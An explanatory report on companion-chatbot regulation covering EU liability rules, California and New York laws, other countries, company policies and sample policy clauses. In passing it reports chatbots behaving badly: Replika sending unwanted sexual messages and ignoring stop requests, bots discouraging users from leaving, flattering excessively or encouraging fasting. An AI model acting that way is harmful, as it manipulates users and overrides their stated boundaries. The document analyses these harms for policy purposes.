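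The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes two of the obstacles users face in the United States. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and it covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A claimant must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A user whose doctor diagnosed a panic disorder could therefore have a claim without physical injury, but a user who felt frightened or disgusted and had no medical condition would not.

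The new directive applies only to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 9, 2026. The reviews in the study date from 2017 to 2023, so the directive can't help the people who wrote them. The older directive still governs earlier products, and it does not mention software or psychological harm. However, a company that substantially modifies a product after that date, including through a software update, may be treated as having released a new one. Companion companies update their models often, so the new rules may soon cover existing apps.

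The researchers also overstate how easily a user could prove a defect. They suggest that the many complaints about Replika, along with its sexualised advertising, would help to establish one through the directive's *presumption of defectiveness*. But a court can presume a defect only in certain cases, such as when the company withholds relevant evidence, breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or sells a product that obviously malfunctions in normal use. It can also do so when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Complaints and advertisements do not trigger them automatically, but they are still useful evidence because a court must consider how a company presented its product and how much safety people could expect from it.

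The second part of the argument no longer holds because the European Commission has withdrawn the proposed AI Liability Directive. It announced the plan to withdraw in February 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would also have done less than the researchers say. They describe it as introducing a duty of care, but it would mainly have given claimants easier access to evidence and, when a company had breached a duty under some other law, a presumption about causation.

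For harm from older versions of a chatbot, Europeans must mostly rely on national negligence rules, which vary. EU data protection law also allows compensation for distress, but only if unlawful use of personal data caused it. If a chatbot frightens a user by falsely claiming to watch through the camera, that alone would probably not meet the test, because the company may not have collected any images.

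## What do the new companion chatbot laws require?

New US state laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to respond when a user talks about suicide. Many also restrict how a chatbot may behave towards children. The laws do much less for adults, who wrote many of the complaints about Replika. They set duties that a company must meet before anyone is injured, whereas a lawsuit usually comes afterward.

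### Twelve states, at least fourteen laws

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws on September 1, 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Since that count, California and New York have each added a second law, bringing the total to at least fourteen in the same twelve states. More may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states this year.

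The laws in Tobey and colleagues' count have four main elements:

- *Disclosure.* All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. Some require this once and others repeatedly during a long conversation.
- *Crisis protocols.* All twelve require a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Several also cover eating disorders or violence towards others.
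- *Protection of minors.* Ten had extra rules for minors, such as blocking sexual content or offering parental controls. New York's second law leaves Rhode Island as the only exception.
- *Professional claims.* Several forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals. Colorado's law also covers dietitians and lawyers, among others.

The laws differ in which chatbots they cover. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any chatbot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover only those that have human-like features and sustain a relationship. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that tech companies have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

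Most states protect a minor only if the company knows, or has reason to know, the user's age. Colorado and Georgia require companies to make a reasonable effort to estimate it.

Connecticut has the most unusual rule. Other states generally require reasonable measures to prevent harmful replies, but Connecticut bars companies from offering companion chatbots to minors at all if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Read literally, the rule could keep nearly every companion chatbot away from minors, because replies are partly random and almost any language model is capable of a harmful one. California lawmakers passed a bill with a similar test in 2025, described in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he was concerned that it might amount to a ban for minors.

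If a user keeps talking about suicide after the chatbot has given them a helpline number, Oregon's law requires the company to provide "additional intervention", designed using clinical best practices and expertise. Repeating the same referral would probably not be enough. This would matter in a case like that of Adam Raine, whom ChatGPT directed to help more than 100 times, according to OpenAI. Hawaii's law and California's first law both require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. Tobey and colleagues count this as an indirect reference to clinical practice, but name Hawaii's as the only law besides Oregon's that refers to clinical practice at all.

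### California's first law, SB 243

California's SB 243 has applied since January 1, 2026. The law (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not on how the company sells it, so Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) expect it to include some general assistants.

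The operator has these duties:

1. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, it must clearly say that it is not one.
2. The operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. Without one, the chatbot may not talk to anyone.
3. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.
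4. It must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
5. From July 2027, it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made and what protocols it uses.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the third duty doesn't clearly cover a written sex scene in which the chatbot never tells the minor to do anything, although many Replika reviewers complained about written role-play.

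### California's second law, SB 1119

Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It replaces companies' duties to users they know are minors with much more detailed ones. The statute's text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

**Age.** The operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. On a phone, it will mostly rely on an age signal from the operating system. Eichen and Leong explain that the system collects an age at account setup, then sends apps the user's age range (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). In a web browser, where there may be no signal, the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Draft regulations under that law allow facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs, but not a user's own statement. The phone signal may be weaker than these methods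 because it depends on the age someone entered at setup.

A company that excludes children has to check users' ages and publish how it does so, but most of the other duties don't apply to it.

**Risk assessment.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess whether it could cause children physical, financial or severe psychological harm, invade their privacy or discriminate against them. The operator must describe its tests, justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. A "substantial modification" includes any update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. An update like the one that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable in April 2025 would probably qualify.

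**Safety policy.** The operator must publish a general description of how it prevents and responds to these harms, checks ages, handles crises and restricts advertising.

For children, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its push notifications must be off by default, and chats are limited to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Character.AI's users average about that long, so the limit would affect heavy users considerably. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults. The memory rules are somewhat looser for users aged 16 and 17.

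The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from behaving in fourteen ways towards children. These include expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, flattering a child excessively, discouraging breaks, presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going, and encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Several of these match problems that researchers have measured, such as chatbots trying to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye and supporting a plan to fast.

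**Crises.** If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It should not notify the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

An independent auditor must check the operator's compliance by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that. The operator publishes a summary, but any full report that the state's attorney general obtains stays confidential.

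Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032. That exemption probably covers every company whose main product is a companion app. Character.AI's annualized revenue in August 2026, for example, was about $64 million. The early audits will therefore mostly cover large companies with general assistants.

SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties start on July 1. It appears to remove SB 243's duties to known minors in January. If so, for six months California would still require a crisis protocol and disclosure to users who might be misled, but not break reminders or the measures against sexual content.

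Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over some violations, but for emotional harm they must show serious distress. Earlier versions of the bill, preserved by CalMatters (2026), would have let children seek punitive damages and would have created a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk, but lawmakers dropped both provisions.

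### New York's twelve prohibited features

New York's first law requires disclosure and a crisis protocol. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second, S9051B, on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars companies from providing twelve "unsafe" features to minors (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026).

| Subject | What the chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Seeming human | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine |
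| Relationship | Claim a personal, professional or authority relationship; offer personal opinions or emotional appeals; flatter the user; ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions; use any other companionship feature that the attorney general prohibits by regulation |
| Memory | Use health or personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session |
| Danger | Promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encourage secrecy or isolation; put engagement ahead of safety guardrails; produce sexually explicit content |

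The law also affects adults, because a company may provide these features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. An adult who declines an age check can therefore get only a chatbot without them. The company must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must normally delete the information right after the check.

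California requires "reasonable measures" against bad replies, but New York's law has no such wording. The New York definition covers features that produce a prohibited reply "at any point" in an interaction, so one compliment could arguably break the law even if the company tried hard to prevent it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the law doesn't specify whether each message counts separately. If each does, 100 flattering messages could cost the company up to $2.5 million. A court could also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

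Supporters welcome the law's breadth. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, calls it the country's strongest AI safety law for children. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that several of the law's categories are broad and somewhat undefined, so it is unclear when ordinary responsiveness becomes illegal. Her criticism seems right for flattery and personal opinions. If a 16-year-old asks whether an essay is any good, an encouraging answer could be useful feedback or sycophancy.

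New York's memory rule could also do harm. It has no stated exception for safety, so a chatbot might have to disregard what a teenager said about suicide the day before. The state's crisis protocol still applies, and regulations could clarify how it fits with the memory rule. California's memory rule exempts information needed to keep a child safe.

### Public Citizen's model law

The advocacy group Public Citizen has drafted a model law for states. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026) includes the full text. The law would bar minors from companion products. They could use other chatbots only if those lacked "human-like features", such as stating emotions or inviting attachment. Therapy chatbots would be exempt if clinical trial evidence supported them and a licensed professional prescribed and monitored their use.

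| | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B | Public Citizen's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors' access to companions | Allowed, with safeguards | Only without the twelve features | Banned for products that mainly act as companions |
| Maximum state penalty | $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional | $25,000 per violation | $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional |
| Lawsuits by families | Yes, for actual harm from certain violations | No right to sue stated | Yes, for $100 to $750 per incident or actual damages if greater |

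The model law has the lowest penalties of the three but the strictest restrictions on access. Claypool warns lawmakers that children who rely on a companion may be at risk if they lose it overnight, so the model comes with advice to give existing users time to wind down their use while keeping new ones out. New York allowed only 65 days between signing its law and enforcing it.

### Rules in other countries

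The European Union has no law specifically about companion chatbots, but its AI Act covers them. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 5 bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This ban protects adults too, but a chatbot that ignores a user's refusal would not necessarily meet its high threshold.

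Britain's Online Safety Act mainly regulates services where users share content with each other. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that these services include sites where people publish chatbots for others to use. A companion chatbot that a company makes itself and users talk to privately can fall outside most of the Act, though rules on pornography may still apply. The government said in February 2026 that it planned to close this gap.

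Australia regulates companion chatbots through industry codes that eSafety registered in 2025. Since March 2026, the codes have required operators to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm, using age assurance where the risk is high enough.

China's internet regulator proposed some of the most specific rules in a draft published in December 2025. Companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors, and have a person take over when a user talks explicitly about suicide. Unlike the California and New York laws, the draft would also require companions to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and companies to give notice before withdrawing a service.

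### Do the laws address what users reported?

The table compares the main complaints from users with the two newest state laws.

| Reported harm | Protection for minors | Protection for adults |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted sexual messages | California targets romantic interest and obscene material; New York bans sexually explicit content | None specific |
| Ignoring "stop" | No required stop command, though fewer sexual scenes should arise | None specific |
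| Having to correct the chatbot repeatedly | None, and limits on memory could make it worse | None specific |
| Sudden changes or closure | California requires a risk assessment before a major update, but no notice to users | None specific |

If an adult sets Replika to "friend" and it makes a sexual advance, SB 243 doesn't require it to follow the setting or to stop when the user writes "stop". The law entitles the user to be told that Replika is not human, which they already know, and to a crisis referral if they mention suicide. For the unwanted advance, they would have to rely on general negligence, product liability or consumer protection law.

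A 15-year-old in the same position would be much better protected, because California and New York both require companies to curb romantic or sexual behaviour towards minors. But neither state gives even a 15-year-old the right to a stop command that works. If a companion kept returning to a violent story after the teenager asked it to stop, their rules might not apply unless the story promoted self-harm or another listed danger.

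The memory limits could make correcting a chatbot more work. If a teenager in New York writes "don't make jokes about my weight", the company might break the law by using that message the next day, because it concerns the user's health. California allows chatbots to remember user preferences, which could include this one. Lawmakers restricted memory because it can deepen attachment and weaken safeguards, but exempting the boundaries users set would keep most of the protection these limits provide.

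Adults will sometimes benefit from the protections for children. A company that doesn't want to check ages in California must apply them to everyone, and unverified adults in New York must get the restricted version. Many adults would dislike this, however, because they would also lose romance or a companion's memory. Claypool calls for further measures for vulnerable adults, but the model law contains few apart from a duty to respond to emergencies.

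### Free speech

FIRE, which also criticised the Garcia ruling, argues that the First Amendment prevents the government from regulating chatbot speech on the grounds that the speech is misleading or harmful. It also objects to rules that make chatbots remind people they are AI. On this view, New York's ban on chatbots expressing personal opinions would be especially vulnerable, because it applies to every subject.

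No court appears to have ruled on a companion chatbot law yet, so the closest guidance comes from social media cases, which have had mixed results. In February 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked Virginia's default social media limit of one hour a day for users under 16 because the judge thought the trade group NetChoice would probably win its First Amendment challenge (Kalau, 2026). California's time limits for chatbots resemble Virginia's, and a parent can change them.

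Courts have also considered mandatory warnings. In its complaint against a Minnesota law, NetChoice (2026) notes that a court blocked Colorado's warning labels for minors in 2025 and that Colorado has appealed. The group sued New York over similar social media warnings in November (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). A notice that a chatbot is AI should be easier to defend than a mental health warning because it states a simple fact about the product.

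Other rulings favour the states. In June, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis criticise the decision in *netchoice* as a product of moral panic. The Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice had failed to show that algorithmic feeds were protected expression, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. SB 1119 takes its age standard for browsers from the California law at issue in that case. The Supreme Court has also allowed age checks on pornographic sites.

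Chatbots may be easier to regulate than social media because courts haven't settled whether a model's output is speech, while on social media minors read what other people have written. California's rules on notifications and parental controls seem safer from legal challenge than New York's restrictions on opinions. If a court struck down one part of either law, the rest could survive.

### Privacy and cost

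Age checks can require adults to hand over a face scan or identity document before discussing very private matters. New York's deletion rule and California's age brackets reduce the privacy risk, since an app only needs to learn that someone is an adult. Crisis protocols are harder to reconcile with privacy because they depend on monitoring. California also requires companies to keep records of certain conversations about serious self-harm for at least three years. Those records could help a grieving family find out what happened, but would be damaging if exposed in a data breach.

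Businesses object to the cost. In April 2026, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless lawmakers amended it, but called the bill an important step in the right direction in its letter, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). The committee analysis in the California State Assembly's *SB 1119* also records objections from TechNet, which said the bill overlaps with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network, which said the costs would fall disproportionately on startups.

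The final law addresses some of this by removing the overlapping duties to minors, letting companies assess similar chatbots together, and postponing audits for smaller firms. Small companies must still carry out risk assessments and build parental controls if they admit children. They can avoid most of that work by excluding minors, so some may do so.

The Business Council of New York State warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover homework tools, coding assistants and other products unlike companions. The final law exempts customer service, research and technical tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant that helps with homework would still be covered. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the sponsor, Alex Bores, responded to industry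 opposition by saying lawmakers had to act to prevent more deaths, and that the Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

### Could Congress override the states?

President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that they were increasingly doing so. A president's warning can't cancel a state law, but Congress can pass a federal law that replaces state rules on the same subject, which is called *pre-emption*.

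Several federal proposals this year would pre-empt state AI laws. *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026) describes a House draft covering state laws on AI development, which might not affect rules on how chatbots treat users. That same month, the White House offered to support federal online safety laws for children in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). A Senate draft in September combined pre-emption with a federal duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

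A single national standard would spare companies from following a dozen different definitions and age rules. A federal duty of care could also protect adults, whom the states have mostly left out. But if federal law pre-empted the state laws without imposing an equivalent duty, minors would lose protections, some of which have not yet taken effect.

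## How could these duties be written into company policy?

The new state laws give adults few specific protections, but a company could promise more in its own policy, such as a working stop command or notice before a major change. Many companies already publish statements about safety, but these are often too general for a user to tell whether the company has kept its word.

### What four large developers tell users

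*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), a paper in the Canadian series Balsillie Papers, compared OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. All four make general assistants. The researchers used three methods:

- They searched the companies' websites and terms of use for policies on self-harm, hate speech and personal data, and for the name of someone accountable.
- They read technical documents, such as the system cards in which developers describe how they built and tested a model.
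- They asked an older and a newer chatbot from each company the same five questions, on subjects such as self-harm, abusive messages and the sale of user data.

The table shows what they found on the websites in December 2025.

| Developer | Self-harm policy | Hate speech policy | Use of personal data | Accountable person named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Uses it, with an opt-out | No |
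| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Uses it | No |
| xAI | No | No | Uses it | No |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Uses it, with no opt-out | No |

None of the companies said which employee, manager or board member was responsible for users' welfare. They may have assigned the job internally, but a user with a complaint would not know whom to hold to account. The companies also said little in the technical documents about how they turned the rules in their terms of use into training.

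The chatbots' answers were more detailed than the documents but are the weakest evidence in the study. The researchers acknowledge that a chatbot has no reliable access to its maker's practices and writes a plausible answer instead. According to GPT-4o, OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in, while according to GPT-5, it may do so unless they opt out. DeepSeek's older model answered that personal data is not used for training, and its newer one answered that it is.

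The newer chatbots mostly described more specific procedures, which the researchers read as a sign that developers respond to users' concerns. But newer models were probably also trained on more articles about how chatbots should handle a crisis. xAI's Grok 4 said it follows its crisis protocol "every single time" when a risk is genuine and imminent. Testers would have to simulate such conversations to find out whether that is true.

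OpenAI began to roll out ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026). In October, Common Sense Media tested it, found that it failed in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI tightened its limits on weapons information for teenagers and said it would publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). In November, it released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (OpenAI, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*).

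### What companion companies promise

In MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026), an interviewer suggested that Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, was putting a lot of responsibility on users. Kuyda replied, "No, the responsibility lies with the founders of these companion apps," and added that filters for suicide, self-harm and hate speech "have to exist".

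Published crisis procedures differ in what triggers them. On an older safety page, Replika says the app is only for adults and that nobody should use it in a crisis. It offers a "Get Help" button with nine categories, and a user who taps "I'm in crisis" sees a warning and the number of a US suicide hotline. This relies on a distressed person finding the button. According to CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services*, Chai's software scans every message for self-harm content and, when it finds any, refuses to reply or substitutes a safer answer. It also refers users who express an intent to harm themselves to a crisis service.

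Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) says that its chatbot Pi will acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek support and direct them to local services. The document cites California's SB 243, which requires operators to publish such a protocol. Anthropic has also published one for its assistant Claude. Both documents describe how the chatbot should respond, but users would also need test results to know how often it responds that way.

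Character.AI went furthest in restricting access when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. The company said it had received questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which estimated that the change affected about 10% of 20 million users. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with characters. K-12 Dive reports that the company also promised to fund an independent nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab.

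Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) notes questions about how the company would verify ages. The ban also didn't address past conversations, which were among the data the company put up for sale a year later.

### Design based on consent

In their study of Replika reviews, Namvarpour and colleagues propose building companion chatbots around *affirmative consent*, an idea from feminist writing on sexual violence. Such consent is voluntary, informed and specific, and people can easily give, refuse or withdraw it. Under this standard, users do not agree to sexual messages just by downloading a companion app, and they can refuse such messages even if they agreed to them before.

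The researchers suggest several features:

- *Limits at the start.* Users would set hard limits, which rule a subject out, and soft limits, which call for caution.
- *A "foolproof" safeword.* One word would end an unwanted scene immediately. A traffic-light control could also let users show how comfortable they are.
- *Check-ins and aftercare.* The chatbot would ask whether the user is comfortable, and offer support after an intense conversation.
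- *Remembered boundaries.* Limits would carry over into later conversations, and users could see and control what the chatbot remembers.

They also warn against relying on users' ratings to teach a model what is acceptable. They cite research suggesting that Replika's main users are young men, who are more likely to start offensive conversations with chatbots. A model trained on those users' preferences might treat everyone else badly. They prefer methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a developer uses written principles to guide a model's behaviour.

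Replika already had stop phrases, ratings and relationship settings, but reviewers reported that all of them failed. Another list of features will achieve little unless the company makes sure they work. A safeword is more reliable if ordinary software recognises it before the message reaches the model. The software can then leave the sexual scene out of the text it gives the model, which makes the model less likely to continue the scene.

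Consent check-ins are harder to design well. Asking users every few minutes would annoy them, and consent is supposed to be easy to give. A company could instead have its chatbot ask only when a conversation is about to change in kind, for example from romance to sex.

### Recommendations from All Tech Is Human

The nonprofit All Tech Is Human looks beyond sexual content to the company's incentives. Polgar and Ferentinos, in *AI Companions*, set out its four recommendations:

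- Companions should support human relationships and not replace them. They should not claim to be the only one who understands the user, and should sometimes encourage contact with other people.
- Companies should treat emotional manipulation as a safety risk. When a user is grieving or using the app obsessively, the chatbot should not become more intimate.
- Companies should collect little data and keep it briefly. They should ask before using it for anything else, and users who refuse should get the same service.
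- Companies should state who is responsible for harm, submit to independent audits and give users a way to seek redress.

The organisation also lists warning signs, such as measuring success by time spent in the app. It wants boards and investors to require an assessment of a product's emotional impact alongside the usual safety review.

These recommendations draw on more than 25 experts and a survey, which the organisation describes as non-scientific, of 108 people in its own community. In the survey, 45% expected AI companions to have a net negative effect on society over ten years, and 14% expected a net positive one. Only 20% thought that companions could reduce loneliness, although experiments have found that they can in the short term. The survey is useful for learning what concerns people who work on technology policy, but not for judging which safeguards work.

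Researchers have tested parts of some proposals, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Closest evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set at the start and a stop word | Reviewers say Replika's versions failed | How well a version outside the model would work |
| Remembered boundaries | Short reminders reduced drift in tests with simulated users | Whether they work over months of companionship |
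| Check-ins and aftercare | No direct test of the proposal | Whether users would find them helpful or intrusive |
| No clinging replies | Such replies delayed people's departure in randomised experiments | Whether removing them improves well-being |
| Encouraging human contact | No direct test of the proposal | Whether users would act on it |
| Independent audits and board reviews | No comparison of companies with and without them | Whether they reduce harm |

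A company can introduce a stop command without a long trial. Frequent reminders to spend time with other people could help some users and humiliate others, so a company should test them first.

### From a principle to a rule

Nobody can enforce a principle such as "We respect our users' boundaries." Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, when they turned 43 studies into a checklist and applied it to Woebot, a mental health chatbot. Woebot met many of the guidelines, but they found qualities such as transparency and empathy hard to judge. The company had published important information where few users would look. It also mentioned yearly external assessments of its privacy practices without making clear who carried them out.

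An enforceable rule needs six parts. The table applies them to a stop command, with figures chosen only as an illustration.

| Part | Stop-command rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The user presses "Stop" or enters the stop command, at any point in any chat |
| Required behaviour | The software ends the scene before the model writes again, and the chatbot does not return to it unless the user asks |
| Responsible person | The head of product safety, whose name is on the website |
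| Measure | No more than 1 failure in 10,000 uses |
| Deadline | The command works from the next reply, and the company investigates a reported failure within two working days |
| Remedy | The user gets an explanation and a month's refund, and the company suspends role-play on any version that misses the target |

Without a remedy, the company could break the rule at no cost. Without a measure, it could claim success after a handful of demonstrations.

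### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a company tries its stop command in 1,000 test conversations and it works every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

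A perfect score in 1,000 tests can't rule out a failure rate of about 3,000 in a million requests. The true rate may be much lower, but the company hasn't shown that it is. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives roughly the highest failure rate that a perfect score can't rule out, so a target of 1 failure in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests without a failure.

A good product can also fail that standard. A product with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, would still have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. The company could instead run about 47,500 tests and allow one failure. This gives the same 95% assurance, and the good product would pass about 92% of the time. The company must choose the number of tests in advance, because the 95% figure would no longer hold if it could keep testing until the result looked good.

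The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. A company might run 50 scenarios 20 times each and report 1,000 tests. If every repetition of a scenario gives the same result, the company has only 50 independent tests, and a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

The tests must also resemble real use. Testers may enter the command correctly at message 5, while users misspell it, write in another language or need it at message 150. A button avoids the spelling problem. If ordinary software handles the button, most failures will come from bugs that affect a particular phone or app version, so the company should test every version as well as many conversations. It should then check a random sample of real uses, because tests can't anticipate everything.

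### Clauses for other harms

The clauses below show how a company could handle the other main complaints in the same way. The time limits are starting points for negotiation, not figures that research has established.

**Unwanted sexual content**

> Sexual content stays off until an adult turns it on. While it is off, the chatbot must not start or continue a sexual conversation, or send or advertise sexual images. Every quarter, the head of product safety publishes the number of breaches per million conversations. When a user reports a breach, the company fixes the fault or disables the feature within two working days and refunds that month's subscription.

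The ban on advertising covers the blurred pictures that Replika used to promote paid upgrades. Friendship is the default, and adults who want erotic role-play have to change one setting.

**Corrections that last**

> When a user tells the chatbot never to do something, the app offers to save the instruction as a boundary. The software includes saved boundaries in the model's input for every reply until the user deletes them. The head of engineering tests whether the chatbot still follows them 10, 100 and 1,000 messages after a user sets them, and again before each model update. If an update makes the chatbot violate more than 1% of test boundaries, the company delays or reverses the update and tells affected users within a week.

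Twenty boundaries of 30 tokens each would take up 600 tokens, or 7.5% of an 8,000-token context window. That leaves enough room for the conversation, but if a user saved hundreds, the software would have to merge them or select among them. The app asks before saving a boundary because "never say that again" may be a line in a story. This clause would also need to be adjusted for minors in New York, where the new law restricts what a chatbot may remember about them.

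**Crisis response**

> If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or describes self-harm, starvation or drug abuse as a way to cope, the chatbot must not encourage it and must show a suitable local helpline in the same reply. If the user continues to discuss the subject, the app offers a live connection to a counsellor. A licensed clinician on staff tests these responses monthly in conversations of at least 100 messages and publishes the failure rate. The company investigates any encouragement of self-harm within 24 hours and withdraws the character or model version until it has fixed the problem.

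The clause covers starvation and drug abuse because a chatbot gave simulated users dangerous encouragement on both, though it handled open talk of suicide well. The clause doesn't make calling the police automatic, because the user may be writing fiction.

**Notice before major changes**

> The company gives 30 days' notice before it noticeably changes a companion's personality, memory or permitted subjects, and keeps the old version available for 30 days afterwards. If safety requires an immediate change, the company explains it in the app the same day. The head of product records the reason for any shorter notice and reports how many active users received notice in time. Users can claim a refund for any paid feature the company removes.

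The policy needs a test for "noticeably", or the company could call every update minor. The company could ask a few hundred volunteers to chat with the old and new versions without knowing which is which. If they can reliably tell the two apart, the company should notify users. An operator that rents its model may not be able to keep the old version running, so its contract would need to require enough warning from the developer.

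**Complaints**

> Every chat has a report button. A named complaints officer acknowledges each report within one working day. A person decides it within ten working days, or within one if it involves a threat, a minor or talk of suicide. With the user's permission, the officer reads the relevant chat before concluding that the user's own messages caused the problem. The company publishes how often it meets these deadlines. A user who disagrees with the decision can appeal to an outside reviewer, who can order a correction or refund.

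*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* recommends that governments require a complaints portal and a responsible person. The rule that staff must read the chat should stop them from blaming users without checking.

**Closure or sale**

> The company gives 90 days' notice of a closure and lets users export their chats, memories and persona. It transfers personal data to a buyer only if the user agrees and the buyer accepts this policy. It deletes everyone else's data within 30 days of the sale, including all minors' data and any risk scores, except records that a court or pending claim requires. The data protection officer certifies the deletion, and users can enforce this clause against the buyer.

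Character.AI's policy shows why the wording matters. The company promises not to sell personal information, but a copy of the policy kept by ConductAtlas allows the company to disclose "certain information" to another company during a merger or sale of assets. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the first contract the company negotiated put no privacy limits on the buyer.

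The genetic testing company 23andMe had a clearer policy when it went bankrupt. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, every version since 2007 had warned customers that a buyer might acquire their data and said that the same privacy requirements would apply to that buyer. The illustrative clause goes further by asking for users' agreement. But a person who misses the message, perhaps because they are in hospital, could lose a companion they care about.

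A company's policy can't fully control what happens to data in a bankruptcy, because the court can still approve a sale that breaks the policy. The law firm Spencer Fane advises AI companies to address later uses of data in their terms in advance, but notes that a sale may not override privacy laws such as the EU's.

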